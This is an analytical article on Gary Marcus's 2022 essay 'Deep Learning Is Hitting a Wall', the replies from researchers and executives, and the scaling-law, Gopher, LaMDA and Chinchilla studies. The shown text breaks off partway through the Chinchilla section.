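# "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall": the 2022 essay, the replies to it and what happened next

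## What the essay said and how firmly it said it

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus on March 10, 2022. He argued that deep learning, the technique behind most artificial intelligence (AI) at the time, might be close to the point where more data and larger models stop helping much. He thought that machines people can trust would also need an older technique, symbol manipulation. Leading researchers and company heads mocked the essay, and "hitting a wall" became a stock phrase in later arguments about whether AI progress was slowing.

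### Deep learning, scaling and symbols in early 2022

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to find patterns in large amounts of data. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, explained it with handwritten digits. The network takes an image of a digit, passes it through layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and produces a label from 0 to 9. A procedure called back-propagation adjusts these strengths (the network's parameters) example by example, until each image tends to produce the right label. The basic idea was decades old, but it became the dominant approach in the field after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network of 60 million parameters on roughly a million labeled photographs and got the best results yet on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects.

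A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it produces a likely continuation, and users can pose many tasks in that form, from answering a question to drafting a newspaper column. When the essay appeared in March 2022, the best-known model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. Most of the essay's first readers had never used a large language model, because ChatGPT, which brought such models to the general public, did not come out until November 2022.

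Scaling means making a model better by using more parameters, data and computing power. The case for it rested largely on a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who measured how a language model's error in predicting text fell as each of the three grew. The error followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in computing power, for example, cut it by about the same proportion. Some of the trends held across increases of more than ten-million-fold. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, and many hoped that enough scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human intelligence.

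In symbol manipulation, by contrast, a programmer or mathematician writes an explicit rule over variables, and a machine applies it. In Marcus's example, someone who knows that x = y + 2 and that y = 12 can substitute 12 for y and get 14. The rule holds for every number, including ones nobody has tried. Nearly all ordinary software works this way, and so did most AI research before the rise of deep learning. Marcus wanted hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation.

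### Marcus, and the wall before 2022

Marcus, born in 1970, wrote his doctoral thesis on rules and exceptions in word forms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under the psychologist Steven Pinker. With Pinker and others, he studied why children say "goed" for "went". Psychologists then disagreed about whether such errors show a mental rule (add "-ed") or whether a neural network without rules could produce them too, and Marcus sided with those who argued for rules. He became a professor at New York University and founded the machine learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. By 2022 he was executive chairman of a robotics company, Robust AI.

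Much of Marcus's later criticism goes back to a 1997 experiment, which he described again in the 2018 paper. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to copy the examples and some even numbers they had not been trained on, such as 6 and 14. Given 15, they returned 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the last output unit had never been trained to produce a 1 and continued to produce 0. Adding units and layers made no difference. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy every digit. Marcus concluded that such networks fill in the gaps between their examples but fail outside the range the examples cover. He described many of the weaknesses of the much larger networks of 2018 as extensions of this problem.

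Marcus first applied the point to deep learning in The New Yorker on November 25, 2012, the year of the ImageNet result. He wrote that deep learning was a better ladder, but that a better ladder does not necessarily get you to the moon. He reused the line on a slide in 2023 in *A very very brief history of AI so far*. In the 2012 article, he also wrote that deep learning had no way to represent causal relationships, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to draw logical inferences. He quoted the passage in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) and added that, as far as he knew, nobody had earlier said in print that deep learning would not be a cure-all.

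Marcus first wrote of a wall in his 2018 paper, whose opening section is titled "Is deep learning approaching a wall?" He answered that it "may well be". He listed ten concerns, among them that deep learning needs very large amounts of data, transfers poorly to slightly changed tasks, cannot tell causation from correlation and gives answers that people cannot fully trust. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". He also cited leading figures in the field. François Chollet, a Google researcher, had written of "diminishing returns" in vision and speech, and Hinton had told a reporter that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation.

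Other researchers answered within a day. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich objected in at least ten tweets that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings, and that they translated languages better than any symbolic system ever had. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich and said the number of valuable recommendations from Marcus was "exactly zero". The report ended with the question of whether deep learning was "hitting a wall as argued in Marcus' paper". Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, credits Marcus with coining the term in the 2022 essay, but Synced had used the phrase about his work four years earlier.

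Critics were not the only people to use the phrase. Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told Wired in December 2019 that the field was about to "hit the wall", as Mic reported in *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*. In the same interview, which Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019) also covered, he said that the field was "still progressing fast". Pesenti evidently expected a wall while seeing fast progress, so the metaphor is a poor guide to what a speaker is predicting.

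*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), published two years before the essay, put Marcus's case more harshly. Its example was GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Told that someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". Told that two of six frogs had left a log and three had joined, it put the number on the log at seventeen. The paper's "strongest, most central claim" was that if AI systems lack detailed internal models of the world that they can reason over, they "will forever resemble GPT-2", right in some cases and never dependable. Because of the "if", a better system would not necessarily refute the claim, since anyone could say that the system had acquired such models.

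### The argument from radiology to hybrids

The 2022 essay opens with a failed forecast by Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. In 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, "not a single radiologist has been replaced". He presented the forecast as typical of a field that had followed one fashion after another for decades and seldom delivered. He wrote "I seriously doubt it" in reply to Hinton's 2020 statement that deep learning would be able to do everything.

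His reason for doubt was that deep learning recognizes patterns and works best where rough results will do. His phone found an old photograph of a rabbit because it resembled other pictures labeled "rabbit", and it did little harm if the phone sometimes mixed up his two children. But in medicine or driving, a single error can kill. The errors come mainly with "outliers", inputs unlike anything in the training data, as the odd numbers were in the 1997 experiment. A Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode recognized neither a person standing in the middle of the road nor the stop sign the person was holding, so the driver had to take over. One image classifier mistook an apple for an iPod because a piece of paper with "iPod" on it was stuck to the front, and another mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplow.

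Marcus turned next to language models. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had given GPT-3 a short story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Another team, which had considered using GPT-3 for counseling, found that it could encourage a user to commit suicide. Newer systems that OpenAI had built to fix such faults still made up authoritative-sounding nonsense, now called hallucination. Marcus concluded that GPT-3 could not reason about even the most basic everyday events. That conclusion goes further than the evidence in the essay, which consisted of a handful of prompts with bad outcomes and no count of how often the model did well.

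The proposed remedy was scale. Marcus made two objections to the hope that people drew from the scaling laws, and these mattered most for the later dispute. First, Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, which is not the "deep comprehension" that true AI would require, so the curve could keep improving while comprehension did not. Second, a scaling law is an observed trend and is not guaranteed to continue. He compared it with Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which held for decades and then arguably slowed.

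Third, Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited studies from DeepMind and Google in which larger models had improved less, or not at all, on measures such as truthfulness, toxicity and common sense. He also warned makers of driverless cars, who he thought had bet on scaling when they should have been working on better reasoning.

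The second half of the essay argues for adding symbols to deep learning. Marcus argued that symbols let a system go beyond its examples, because a rule over variables applies even to cases that don't resemble anything the system has seen before. His main evidence was a contest in the computer game NetHack at the end of 2021, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries. He granted that purely symbolic systems had done badly at recognizing images and speech, and he did not want to return to symbols alone. His example of a sensible mixture was the spell-checker, which can use both written rules and records of how millions of people have corrected their own typing.

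Marcus said the field had not already combined the two because of "bad blood". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks were very limited, and interest in neural networks, along with some of the funding, dried up for more than a decade. Hinton edited a journal issue in 1990 that tried to join the two traditions, but later turned against symbols. At a Stanford workshop in 2015 he compared them to the aether, the substance physicists once wrongly thought light travelled through. By Marcus's account, when he asked Hinton about the talk in the coffee break, Hinton told him to go away. Hinton later told European Union leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake". Marcus admitted that he had never fully understood Hinton's reasons, and his explanation of them is one party's guess. At most, this history explains why few laboratories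 worked on hybrids, not whether hybrids would do better.

For that, Marcus gave four reasons:

- Much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, and it would be wasteful for a machine to relearn all of it from scratch.
- Deep learning on its own still struggled with arithmetic, and a hybrid might be more powerful than either method alone.
- Symbols were better suited to reasoning through complex situations, to representing how parts make up wholes, to searching large databases and to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design does what it should.
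- Deep learning systems are black boxes, whose developers often do not know why they give a wrong answer or how to correct it other than by gathering more data.

The second reason and most of the third compare the two methods as they stood in 2022, so better neural networks could weaken them. The first is incomplete, because text is itself symbolic and language models train on millions of recipes and historical accounts. Marcus meant knowledge in a form that a program can look up and reason over exactly.

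The essay ended more hopefully than its title suggests. Marcus wrote that hybrids were gaining ground and that two of DeepMind's best-known successes were already hybrids: AlphaGo, which joined neural networks to a symbolic search through moves in Go, and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He felt "some optimism about AI" for the first time in 40 years.

### From reports to conjectures

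The word "wall" appears only in the title, which states as a present fact that deep learning is hitting one. Marcus qualifies the closest sentence in the text with "may" and "perhaps". His other claims vary just as much in how firmly he makes them.

| Claim | Marcus's wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning has not replaced radiologists | "not a single radiologist" | Report of the present |
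| Deep learning systems fail on unusual inputs | "frequently succumb to stupid errors" | Report of the present |
| Larger models stop improving on some measures | "scaling starts to falter" | Report of the present |
| Scaling as a whole is near its limits | "may already", "perhaps already" | Hedged guess |
| The scaling laws will break down | "might not hold forever" | Hedged guess |
| AI will have to take up symbols again | "very likely" | Hedged guess |
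| Hybrids are the best way forward | "seems" | Hedged guess |
| Investors in driverless cars will lose their money | "If scaling doesn't get us to safe autonomous driving", "could" | Conditional warning |
| Deep learning will prove a small part of trustworthy AI | "In time we will see", "only a tiny part" | Open conjecture |
| One method alone will never suffice | "No single AI approach will ever be enough" | Open conjecture |

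Readers in 2022 could check the essay's claims about existing systems by looking up the studies or typing prompts into GPT-3. Those claims alone imply nothing about whether deep learning was hitting a wall. GPT-3's mistakes are evidence of a wall only if we assume that larger models of the same kind will keep making them. Marcus supported that assumption with the handful of scaling studies and his general view of how neural networks generalize.

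The warning about driving applies only if driverless cars fail, and it uses "could" to describe what would happen to investors then. It would still not be false if the cars failed and the investors recovered something. The warning includes no estimate of how large the risk was.

Marcus was most careful about the limits of scaling, where a few years of new models would show whether he was right. He did not hedge his long-term predictions. He wrote "In time we will see" about how much of a trusted AI would be deep learning, but he gave no date, and nobody can check the prediction until someone builds an AI that everyone trusts.

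Marcus put almost no dates or thresholds on his own claims in the essay. He named no score that the next model would fail to reach and no year by which progress would have slowed. The dated forecasts in the essay are other people's. Hinton had named an occupation and a period of five years, so Marcus could hold him to both. Marcus answered "Maybe, but maybe not" to a promise by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that computers would read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years.

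The key terms were loose as well. Marcus proposed no test for "genuine comprehension", so if a model passed a new test, someone could always object that it was the wrong one. "Diminishing returns" was also ambiguous. Under a power law, each further improvement of the same size takes a larger increase in scale than the one before, so returns in that sense had been diminishing from the start, as Kaplan and colleagues' equation had already shown. To make the phrase a prediction, Marcus would have had to say how far below the curve the next models would fall. "Deep learning" had no clear boundary either. If AlphaGo counts as a hybrid because a search procedure guides its neural networks, then a language model that can call a calculator may count as one too, and its success could be credited to either deep learning or Marcus's position.

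In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus went through about twenty statements from the essay and found none of them wrong. He marked most of them "still true", several "pending/still true", and the one about deep learning as a tiny part of trustworthy AI "conjecture still open". He wrote that he would change little beyond updating the examples and "slightly softening the title", to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months…*, from early 2025, he added that he had written the essay "too soon" and had been "agnostic" in 2022 about how many more leaps would come. He also conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system such as OpenAI's research assistant, Deep Research, might work.

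Marcus (2026) complained in a post on X in May that many people misremember the essay or never read it. He wrote that it was about whether scaling language models alone would lead to AGI, and about the need for symbolic tools, not about AI's potential upper limits. That fairly describes the second half and the two objections to the scaling laws, but it omits the statement that AI "may already be running into scaling limits", which comes closest to what the title announced. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, also left that statement out when he reprinted the paragraphs on comprehension and Moore's law as central to the piece, although it opens the next paragraph of the essay. The 2024 list of graded claims omits it too.

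## How researchers and company leaders replied in 2022

Marcus estimated that hundreds of people on Twitter loved the essay and thousands hated it, and he suspected that few in either group had read past the title. The best-known replies came a month or two later, when deep learning researchers could cite new systems from OpenAI and DeepMind as evidence of progress.

### The jokes of April and May

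On April 6, 2022, OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, a system that draws pictures from written descriptions. In *Move over, Photoshop*, Kahn (2022) showed Fortune's readers a photorealistic corgi on a beach, which a user could produce just by typing "a corgi on a beach". Later that month Sam Altman wrote on Twitter, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". He named neither Marcus nor the essay, but, as Marcus pointed out in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, the picture posted with the tweet resembled the essay's artwork. Altman gave no reason for thinking the skeptic wrong, unless he meant DALL-E 2 itself as the reason.

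Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, replied with a picture that DALL-E 2 had made of the essay's title. The system garbled the words, to what Marcus called his "eternal amusement". Text inside pictures was a known weakness, which *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (Swimmer963, 2022) listed along with realistic faces and complex arrangements of several objects. Brockman's picture was decent evidence for both sides, because DALL-E 2 had the new ability to illustrate almost any sentence but could not copy a six-word title.

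The discussion of Swimmer963's list included a more direct answer to Marcus than either joke. Someone asked whether more computing power and data would fix DALL-E 2's faults, and whether returns had begun to diminish. Another participant replied that researchers had "not topped out on pretty much any scaling curve", in language, images or anything else. This contradicts the essay's suggestion that the field might already be running into scaling limits.

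Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, made the meme that Marcus liked best, a picture of a stomping robot. Elon Musk reposted it two years later. Marcus wrote about the repost the same day in *26 months of ridicule and failure*, whose title suggests a date around May 2024. In his 2025 Fortune article, Marcus named Musk among the people who had publicly ridiculed him over the essay, but his only example was a mocking meme from June 2024, possibly the same one. In the spring of 2022, Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet on it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*.

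Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on Facebook on May 7 that AI was not "hitting a wall" and that cars with AI-powered driving assistance "aren't hitting walls, or anything else either". LeCun's pun on the title does little to rebut the essay's passage on driving, because driving assistance leaves a person in charge and Marcus was worried about cars without one.

### "It's all about scale now"

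The most quoted statement of that spring was a reply to an article about DeepMind's Gato, not to Marcus. Gato, introduced in May, was a single system that could perform hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. A writer at The Next Web was unimpressed and compared it to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that can be played 600 ways. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, answered that article on May 14 with a Twitter thread, which The Next Web reprinted in *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote, adding that solving the remaining challenges of scaling was "what will deliver AGI".

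De Freitas then wrote that research on scaling was needed and "philosophy about symbols" was not, since large networks have "no issue creating them and manipulating them". This is a real objection to the second half of the essay, because if a network can learn to use symbols from data, as children learn algebra, nobody has to build symbol manipulation into it.

Marcus replied the same day in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the first post of his newsletter. He thought the remark about symbols was "perhaps a rebuttal" to his own campaign. He objected first that many enthusiasts for neural networks had spent decades arguing against symbols, so it was odd to hear that networks had been able to handle them all along. His second objection was that DALL-E 2 still could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue cube. The first objection is about the history of the field and has no bearing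 on what networks can do. The second does, but one image generator's failure in 2022 doesn't show whether a larger or better-trained one would also fail, and that was what de Freitas's claim was about.

De Freitas's thread called for more than size, though people often cite it as the purest statement of the belief that size is all that matters. He wanted models that were bigger, but also safer, more efficient and faster, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". He named S4, a new design for handling very long sequences, as an example of research the field needed. When Marcus quoted the list in 2025 as an example of the faith that more data and more chips would suffice, he cut it off after "compute efficient" and put "[etc]" for the rest. He had been more generous in 2022, when he wrote that de Freitas "knows full well" that making models bigger is not enough. Marcus's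 2023 summary, that a DeepMind executive had declared AGI "basically" solved, overstates a thread that was mostly a list of things still to do.

The two men agreed that new ideas were needed but disagreed about where to find them. De Freitas expected them to come from engineering. Marcus complained that, apart perhaps from "smarter memory", nothing in De Freitas's list came from cognitive psychology, linguistics or philosophy. De Freitas also appealed to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues from the history of AI that general methods using ever more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Marcus called Sutton "only half right". He granted that data-driven methods had mostly done better so far, but said nearly all the world's software still depended on knowledge that people had written into it. His example was Flash Fill, a spreadsheet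 feature that uses classical programming to pick up a pattern from a single case.

He added that success on some problems does not guarantee success on all of them, and called thinking otherwise "sheer inductive folly". The warning is sound, but it applies to Marcus's own argument as well as to Sutton and de Freitas's extrapolation from past successes. He expected the errors to continue partly because they had not changed since Steven Pinker and the philosopher Jerry Fodor described them in 1988.

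Marcus later wrote that de Freitas never replied. Murray Shanahan, a colleague of de Freitas's at DeepMind, agreed with Marcus on the main point. Shanahan wrote that he saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalization. So even researchers at the company that built Gato disagreed about scaling.

### The anniversary interviews

LeCun returned to the subject later in May, within weeks of his joke about cars and walls, in a post about the wider dispute over recent progress. He wrote that scaling was necessary but not sufficient, and that the field was still missing some fundamental concepts.

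LeCun said much the same, at more length, to the technology news site VentureBeat, which interviewed leading researchers in 2022 ahead of the tenth anniversary of the ImageNet result. He said there were "no walls being hit" and that progress was "accelerating, if anything", though there were "obstacles to clear" whose solutions were "not entirely known". He disagreed with people who thought the field had it all figured out and only needed bigger models, and he had just published a blueprint for machines that would learn more as animals and humans do. He also named autonomous driving as a problem that had absorbed huge resources and remained unsolved, which does not fit easily with the May 7 post. He said that others had underestimated the problem but that he had not.

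Geoffrey Hinton told VentureBeat that deep learning "hasn't hit a wall" and that recent progress had been "amazing". He gave much of the credit for it to better computer hardware. Neural networks had become good at machine translation many years sooner than he had expected, and he predicted big advances in robotics, with more agile and dexterous machines. Hinton did not say in these remarks whether larger models would be enough. He also expected researchers to find alternatives to back-propagation that would run on a different kind of hardware.

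Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who created ImageNet, found parts of the debate "a bit contrived". She disliked both extremes, that AI was all wrong and that AGI was around the corner, and thought the public quarrel was a popularized version of a subtler scientific one. Computer vision, including systems such as DALL-E, had moved faster than she expected, but she would "never want to think" that deep learning as it then stood was the end of the exploration.

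Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, sided with the doubters. She allowed that 2012 had brought some "qualitative breakthroughs" in labeling images, but wrote that if Hinton and LeCun meant "anything grander than that, it's all hype". She did not think that current models of language and vision were substantial steps toward AGI. Her reasons differed from Marcus's, and nothing she told VentureBeat supports adding symbols. She was more concerned about biased models, companies that did not test their claims, and a lack of regulation.

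### Three different claims

Critics could dispute at least three things in the essay: its title, its suggestion that progress was slowing, and its argument that scaling would not be enough. Most of them disputed only one or two of these.

| Who | The title | Whether progress had slowed | Whether scaling is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Brockman, Bach | Mocked it | No argument | No argument |
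| LeCun | Rejected it | No, it was speeding up | No |
| De Freitas | Did not mention it | "The Game is Over!" | Yes, along with better memory, data and efficiency |
| Shanahan | Did not mention it | Did not say | Doubted it |
| Hinton | Rejected it | No | Did not say |
| Li | Found the debate contrived | No, vision had beaten her expectations | Expected more exploration |
| Bender | Did not discuss it | Little progress beyond narrow tasks | Current models were not substantial steps toward AGI |

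Only de Freitas defended the view that Marcus most wanted to attack, and he did so with a long list of additions. In 2025, Marcus gave a different account, quoting the essay's two objections to the scaling laws and then writing that almost the whole elite of deep learning "fought back". But the remarks he quoted from Altman and LeCun don't mention scaling laws, and LeCun agreed with him that scaling would not be enough. Most of the criticism had been about the essay's title, as Marcus suspected.

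LeCun's two positions are consistent if the title is read as a claim about deep learning as a whole. Large language models are one kind of deep learning, and a researcher can expect them to fall short while expecting other neural networks to succeed. According to Marcus, in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, LeCun later defended himself this way, saying the title was too broad. Marcus answered that language models were the best deep learning had to offer, and that no other form of it had solved reasoning or hallucination either, so deep learning had hit a wall on these issues "until some new technique is invented". That qualification makes the claim much weaker than the title. LeCun could accept that a new technique was needed and still call the result deep learning.

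LeCun and Marcus disagreed more deeply about the remedy. LeCun hoped for networks that learn how the world works largely by themselves, and that June he and the philosopher Jacob Browning published an essay disputing Marcus's view of symbols. Only a few replies engaged with the substance in this way. In another, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) questioned whether a model's silly mistakes prove that it lacks some ability that humans have.

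LeCun and Marcus disagreed about whether progress had slowed partly because they were counting different things. LeCun pointed to translation, text generation and image synthesis. Marcus told VentureBeat that "of course there's been progress", but not much on causal understanding, language understanding and reasoning, which he thought AGI would need. Both could have been right about 2022, but neither said how to measure the progress he cared about, so neither could have changed the other's mind in these interviews.

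### What the insiders knew, and what they stood to gain

Statements like these are good evidence of what well-informed people expected. Hinton and LeCun had also held an unpopular view for decades and turned out to be right. Hinton recalled that in 2007 it was considered inappropriate for a conference to have two papers on deep learning, and that by 2013 nearly all computer vision research had switched to neural networks. But the same field had made confident forecasts about radiologists and self-driving cars that had not come true. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* warns that researchers who have proved skeptics wrong before cannot conclude that they will do so again.

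Company leaders may also have known things that Marcus could not. As Marcus noted in 2025, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. Marcus considered GPT-4 a "huge advance" over what existed when he wrote the essay. Anyone who had seen it had good reason to think no wall was near. But Altman's jibe came in April, about four months before that demonstration, and it doesn't show how much he had seen by then. None of the public replies cited unreleased results, so readers could not evaluate any. Even a preview of GPT-4 would have shown only that the next model was much better, not that scaling would lead to AGI or that models would stop making things up.

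Nearly everyone involved had something to lose. Altman and Brockman ran a company whose prospects depended on larger models being worth their cost. De Freitas, LeCun and Hinton all worked for companies that were investing heavily in deep learning. Marcus was a company founder who had argued for a different approach in his book *Rebooting AI*, and his reputation became tied to the essay. In late 2025, he wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that his campaign against scaling "nearly cost me my career". In the same post, he invited readers to join the more than 90,000 subscribers to the newsletter he had started in answer to de Freitas. The dispute was also personal. Altman at some point called Marcus a "troll", and in June 2025, after Marcus had criticized him again, he mocked Marcus's "commitment to the bit", as Futurism reported. These interests are a reason to give less weight to unsupported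 claims from either side, though they don't make the claims false.

LeCun said in May 2022 that scaling was not sufficient, and he repeated this to VentureBeat before ChatGPT existed. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus (2022) complained, with seven examples, that nearly everything LeCun was saying about the limits of current AI had appeared in Marcus's own 2018 paper, which LeCun had called "mostly wrong". Yet Marcus wrote in 2025 that LeCun had turned against language models in December 2022, and he strongly suspected that the cause was ChatGPT, which had just eclipsed Galactica, a language model from LeCun's own company. LeCun's tone about language models may well have hardened after ChatGPT, but Marcus's explanation doesn't fit well with LeCun's earlier statements.

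They have also lasted. In April 2026, LeCun said in a lecture at Brown University that "AI sucks" and that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He still thought human-like intelligence would require a new approach.

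## Measurements of models of different sizes

Marcus's suggestion that scaling was reaching its limits depended on studies that most of the people who answered him in 2022 did not discuss. He relied mainly on three, all of which compare models of several sizes: OpenAI's scaling-law paper, DeepMind's report on the language model Gopher, and Google's report on the language model LaMDA. The Gopher and LaMDA reports support part of what he wrote, but both also contain results that he left out.

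### The scaling law

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text and averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

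Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. They then measured the loss on pages they had held back. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its loss depended on its size in a simple way:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Nc is a constant of about 88 trillion, whose value depends on how the researchers cut text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how much the loss falls as models grow. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. This factor doesn't depend on Nc or on the model's original size. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 at 1.5 billion parameters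 and about 1.93 at 15 billion, which means the typical probability assigned to the correct token rises from 10 percent to a little over 14 percent.

With an exponent this small, the loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the parameters takes 5 percent off the loss, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The exponent was 0.095 for data and only 0.050 for computing power, so halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. Supporters of scaling were impressed by how regular the curve was. Later in 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that the trend had continued for about another hundredfold increase in computing power, with only small deviations.

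Size, data and computing power all had to grow together, though Marcus summarized the finding as networks getting better with more data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that a model "enters a regime of diminishing returns" if its size grows while its data stays fixed, or the other way round. So the law never implied that size alone would be enough, even for predicting words.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) had already accepted Marcus's later objection that the laws "might not hold forever". It reported no sign of the curve bending at the top of its range, but said that the curve "must flatten out eventually" because loss cannot fall below zero. The dispute could therefore only be about when the curve would flatten.

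Marcus also objected that predicting words is not comprehension. That was harder to answer from this paper, which measured almost nothing but prediction. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training pages. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on pages like those used in training. That counts against the idea that the larger models had merely learned patterns specific to websites popular on Reddit, but it still only measures prediction. To find out whether comprehension also improved, researchers had to give models of different sizes the same tasks.

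### What Gopher and LaMDA showed about size

In *Scaling Language Models*, published in December 2021, Jack Rae and colleagues at DeepMind compared six models ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion. They trained each one on 300 billion tokens and tested it on 152 tasks, from school and professional exams to logic puzzles. The largest model, Gopher, did better than earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison.

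Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognizing toxic language. On a test of identifying figures of speech, the model with 7.1 billion parameters got 16.8 percent right and Gopher got 52.7 percent. Size helped much less with mathematics and logical reasoning, and Gopher did worse than some of the smaller models on high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely that scale alone would bring breakthroughs on certain mathematical and logical problems, which is close to Marcus's argument.

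Marcus cited the Gopher report to support his statement that scaling "starts to falter" on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Of the four, his claim about reasoning is the best supported. Gains in common sense were also modest, but partly because the smaller models already did fairly well, which left less room for improvement. The results on toxicity were mixed. Larger models were better at recognizing toxic text but also wrote more of it when given a toxic prompt.

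The report's results on truthfulness contradict Marcus. DeepMind's models improved between 1.4 billion and 280 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Gopher was the first model to do clearly better than chance on the multiple-choice version. Earlier families of models, including GPT-3, had tended to do worse on TruthfulQA as they grew, and Marcus may have had those results in mind when he wrote of research from "DeepMind and elsewhere".

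The LaMDA report, published in January 2022 by Romal Thoppilan and colleagues at Google, described a family of conversation models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Human raters judged whether the models' replies were sensible, specific and interesting (quality), whether they were safe, and whether known sources supported what they stated about the world (factual grounding). Increasing size alone improved quality, improved grounding somewhat and did little for safety. Marcus's claim that larger models of this kind were more fluent "but no more trustworthy" is therefore nearly right about safety but too strong about grounding.

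He also left out the second half of the study. The Google team fine-tuned the models, training them further on a few thousand conversations that paid workers had written and labeled. Fine-tuning raised the models' scores on every measure, in some cases by as much as the team would have expected from a significantly larger model. The team also trained LaMDA to use a search system, a calculator and a translator before it replied. After both changes, sources supported about 73 percent of the replies that made factual claims.

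The omitted half partly supports Marcus's argument and partly weakens it. Google had found that size was not enough and that the remedy included a calculator and a search system, ordinary programs of the kind he wanted to combine with neural networks. But safety and grounding improved when the researchers worked on them directly, and much of the improvement came from training the same neural network on better examples. Someone who read only the essay would think Google had found a problem but no way to reduce it.

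### Chinchilla and PaLM

Nineteen days after the essay, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which changed the advice researchers drew from the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that anyone with more computing power should use most of it for a larger model. For ten times the computing power, their exponents imply a model about 5.4 times as large and about 1.9 times as much data. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

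Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on 3.2 times as much data. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, which used as much computing power as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

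One of their equations shows what had held Gopher back. It splits the loss into three parts, where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

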